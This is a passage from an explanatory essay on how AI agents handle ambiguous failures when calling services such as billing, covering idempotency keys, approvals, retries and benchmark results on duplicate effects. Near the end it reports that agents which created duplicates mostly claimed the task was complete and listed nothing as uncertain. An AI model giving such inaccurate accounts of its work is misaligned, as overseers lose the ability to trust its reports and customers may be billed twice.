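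Keys also expire. Stripe keeps version 1 keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a retry with the old key can create a new charge. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises customers not to retry with either the old key or a new one, but to look up the payment and contact support if that doesn't resolve it. Version 2 keys have a 30-day window. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours and then allows the same key to identify a different request.

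A developer therefore has to know the longest possible delay between two attempts. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard for these keys lets each service choose how long to keep them, but doesn't explain how a client should make sure its retries fit within that time. The delay and the key's lifetime are often set in different places, so each can look reasonable on its own.

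The runtime is a better place to create the key than the model. In two of Li's runs, the agent made up a new key for its retry, and both runs ended in a duplicate. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that a key computed from the request's contents can instead suppress a second identical action that the task requires, such as the second of two equal payments. A safer method is to assign one key to each intended action and save it before the first attempt, so that it survives a restart.

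Even a perfect idempotency key only catches repeats of the same request. If a colleague has already billed the customer by hand, the agent's request has a different key and the service creates another invoice. Zheng and colleagues found the same gap when they based their duplicate check on a marker instead of the effect itself. Preventing the duplicate requires a predicate check, such as "create an invoice only if this order has none".

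### Why a local log can't replace the service's record

A runtime can log every request before sending it and every answer when it arrives, so the agent has a record of what it tried. But after a timeout, the log contains a request without an answer, which looks the same whether the service did nothing, created the invoice or is about to create it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested runtimes by letting services carry out a request and then dropping the response. A runtime that only retried caused duplicates in 53.3% of runs, and one that kept a local log caused them in 51.7%. The log helped little because the runtime could not query the services, so it mostly retried after a failure.

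*Nexus* (2026) also found that preventing duplicates depends on the receiving system. When the runtime automatically reconciled interrupted work, all six test runs finished but left six duplicate effects in total. There were no duplicates once the resource also rejected repeats.

Some agent interfaces leave this protection optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol that requires a key on its ordinary web interface. The MCP version accepts a key but does not require one.

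### Does a retry need a new approval?

If the first request succeeded, a retry with the same idempotency key only returns the original response. If the first request was lost, the retry creates the invoice, so it needs authority at that moment. The gate can't distinguish these cases without the service's record.

It is better for the service to look up the key first, return any saved answer, and check authority only if the request is new. If the approval expires between the two attempts, a service that checks authority first will refuse the retry even when the first request created the invoice. The agent may then wrongly conclude that the customer hasn't been billed.

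A single-use approval creates a similar problem. If the service marks the approval as used in the same transaction as the write, as in Santos-Grueiro's reservations, "already used" means the invoice exists. If a gateway marks it as used before forwarding the request, the same message means only that someone tried to create the invoice. If the agent then gets a new approval and sends a request with a new key, it could bill the customer twice, with a valid approval for each invoice.

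The system proposed by He and Yu keeps an approval reserved after a timeout. To guard against duplicates, it accepts a replacement only with proof that the first attempt has ended without an effect and released its reservation. A company without such proof should at least tell the manager that the first request may still go through, since approving a retry then means accepting the risk of a duplicate.

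The key and the approval also expire separately, and a retry is safe only while both are valid. If an agent's request times out on Friday afternoon and a manager approves a retry on Monday, the approval is current, but a 24-hour key may have expired. A five-minute approval would expire before the key.

As with the rental car, what a late revocation can stop depends on when the service checks authority.

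| When the manager withdraws the approval | Service checks on acceptance | Service checks when it creates the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service accepts the request | No invoice | No invoice |
| While the accepted request waits in a queue | The invoice goes through and is valid under the service's rules | No invoice |
| After the invoice exists | The invoice stands | The invoice stands |

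If the service checks authority when it accepts a request, the company can stop further retries but can't promise the manager that the withdrawal stopped the invoice. In one test case by Zhu and colleagues, the rules required authority at the moment of the effect, but the service didn't enforce this. The effect happened after the authority had expired with every recovery method they used.

A service that recognizes repeated requests can still allow an action that is not permitted. *HoldSpec* (2026) gives the example of card payments, where a shop first reserves an amount and later collects it. A service can handle every repeated request correctly and still let the shop collect money after cancelling the reservation, because the collection is a new request.

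The gate itself can leave an ambiguous outcome. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tested a policy engine that saves each decision before it answers. In one run, the database crashed just after saving a decision, and the engine returned an error. Judging by the engine's code, a retry would have recorded the same call twice, because the engine saved the idempotency key in a separate transaction from the decision.

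### How often agents create duplicates

Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It injects chosen faults and compares the results with a record of every effect. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The table shows how often a duplicate followed each fault. It omits GPT-4.1 because the data for that model are incomplete.

| What went wrong | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
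|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the service had acted | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the service had acted | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout with the request still on its way | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 75% |

These rates apply once a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often agents cause duplicates in ordinary work. Every task also included an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve.

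The leading models nearly always checked after a timeout, so they did well in the first row and poorly in the third. In the last row, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check. Only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

Waiting before the check often failed as well. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a delayed request created a duplicate. Nearly all of them used a query that lagged behind the service, and they counted the lag from the timeout. For instance, an email that went out after 90 seconds took another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so an agent that checked two minutes after the timeout still didn't find it.

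Li compared longer waits with keys, using four models. "Exactly once" means that the agent completed the task and never made a duplicate, even one it later reversed. The times are simulated.

| Method | Exactly once, fixed delay of 90 seconds | Exactly once, delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
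| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys, and the runtime attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting is better if the service has a short, known limit on delays. Otherwise, keys are safer and much faster. The figures for long delays depend on the range Li chose, but if there is no limit, any fixed wait will be too short for some requests.

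In the original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed protection accepted a key. When all eleven did, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without help from the runtime, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Changing the runtime made much less difference. GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, an agent called Hermes and a minimal test program all produced duplicates between 26% and 30% of the time. But adding automatic retries that the model couldn't see reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the runtime repeated the request before the model could check.

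### Checking first, and then perhaps not retrying

A runtime can also do the checking itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that queries the service after an unclear result and retries only if the effect is missing. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice.

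The study used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination. The comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. The leading models in Li's study usually check on their own, so the wrapper would probably help them less.

In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried had a success rate of about 80% and a duplicate rate of 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that each retry adds some risk even after a check. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a duplicate can still occur between the check and the retry if the service doesn't support keys.

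### Judging the history as well as the final state

The wrapped agent succeeded in every account activation at the highest fault level, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate. A score based only on the final state would miss these duplicates, as well as a double charge that the agent later refunded.

Sah and colleagues therefore record every effect on the outside services as well as the final state. They also run each task twice, with and without a fault, to separate agents that can't do the task from those that can't recover. In the runs without a fault, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks. When the service acted but its response was lost, the agents recovered in only 46.7% of the runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded.

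Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. With two commercial models and automatic retries, the recovery rate was 78.4% when the request failed before changing anything and 21.5% when the failure came after the change. Because the retry rule was part of the set-up, these figures are weak evidence of whether the models would have checked before retrying.

Keys helped only where the service supported them, which was three of the 12 test tasks. When every service supported them, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of runs, up from 33.2%, and no run produced a duplicate. But on four tasks where an operation had stopped partway, agents with keys for single calls never recovered. Checking first helped with only one of the four, because the agent also needs a permitted way to repair what it finds.

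Counting only duplicates is the opposite scoring error, because an agent that always gives up would get a perfect score. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes whether the available evidence justified a retry from whether the retry worked. In the invoice example, the agent's decision at 14:00:45 would have been just as unjustified if the first request had been lost.

### Would a planner choose better?

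After an unclear result, an agent may be able to query, wait, retry, undo an earlier step, continue with other work or ask a person. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that considers these choices several steps ahead. It keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence, and a separate safety check blocks any action that could cause a new violation in any of them. A task counts as certified only if it is safely complete in all of these situations, including after any delayed request goes through.

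In a test of the planner's advice, two open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each handled 29 simulated cases twice, once with the available evidence alone and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. With the advice, the models certified 30 of 58 completions, compared with 9 without it. They also proposed fewer unsafe actions, 123 instead of 317, and the safety check blocked all of them.

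In another test without language models, the planner, two sets of fixed rules and a simpler method that looks only one step ahead each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees and took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, while one set of rules incurred 192 units and took 0.14 seconds.

The model comparison shows that recommending a next action helped these two models, but not that planning ahead was the reason, because no model received advice from the fixed rules or a plain list of permitted actions. The rules alone did as well as the planner, so their advice might have helped just as much while using far fewer resources.

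It also can't show how the advice would work with a real service. The planner was given every possible outcome and delay in advance, though not which one would occur, and a company rarely has such a list. The 29 cases were new to the models' test, but Zhu and colleagues had used the same types of task while developing the planner. The two open models are much weaker than the leading ones, which may need less advice.

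### When to stop and ask a person

The agent should stop when no valid key protects a retry, no available check can rule out a delayed request, and a duplicate would do more harm than a delay. It should also stop when the approval has lapsed and the service can't report what happened to the first attempt. The £600 invoice meets these conditions if the service has no keys and no published time limit.

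Stopping too early leaves work unfinished, though. In Zhu and colleagues' 37 cases, a method that stopped immediately completed only the two that were already complete at the start. The better methods completed 28, handed six to a person and left three unresolved. An agent that can't tell whether an invoice was created can still do any work that doesn't depend on it, but it shouldn't email the customer an invoice number when there may be a duplicate.

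What remains undone is a real loss. The customer gets no bill, the sales record stays incomplete, and a payment deadline may pass before anyone responds. If the approval has to stay reserved until the outcome is known, other work that needs it also has to wait. To help the person finish the work, Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff list:

- the exact requests the agent sent
- the effects known to have happened
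- the possibilities still open
- the work that remains and the actions still permitted
- the time and money already spent

The person also needs a better source of information than the agent had. In LIMBO, agents asked a simulated operator for help in 87% of the faults where they had no way to check a write. Of those writes, 13% ended in duplicates, compared with 28% to 31% of unprotected writes that agents could check. But the operator could see the true outcome of every failed request and always told the truth. A real employee might see only the same list of invoices as the agent and need to call the service's support line.

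Agents may ask for help less often when they are told that the runtime is safer than it is. When Li's runtime told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any repeat, the model asked for help in 3% of delayed-request cases, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The runtime's check couldn't detect delayed requests either.

Agents' own reports are a poor basis for deciding when a person should check the outcome. In 90% of the episodes where agents created a duplicate, they reported the task as completed, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. The runtime can detect calls that end without a clear answer and add them to the report, whatever the agent concludes.
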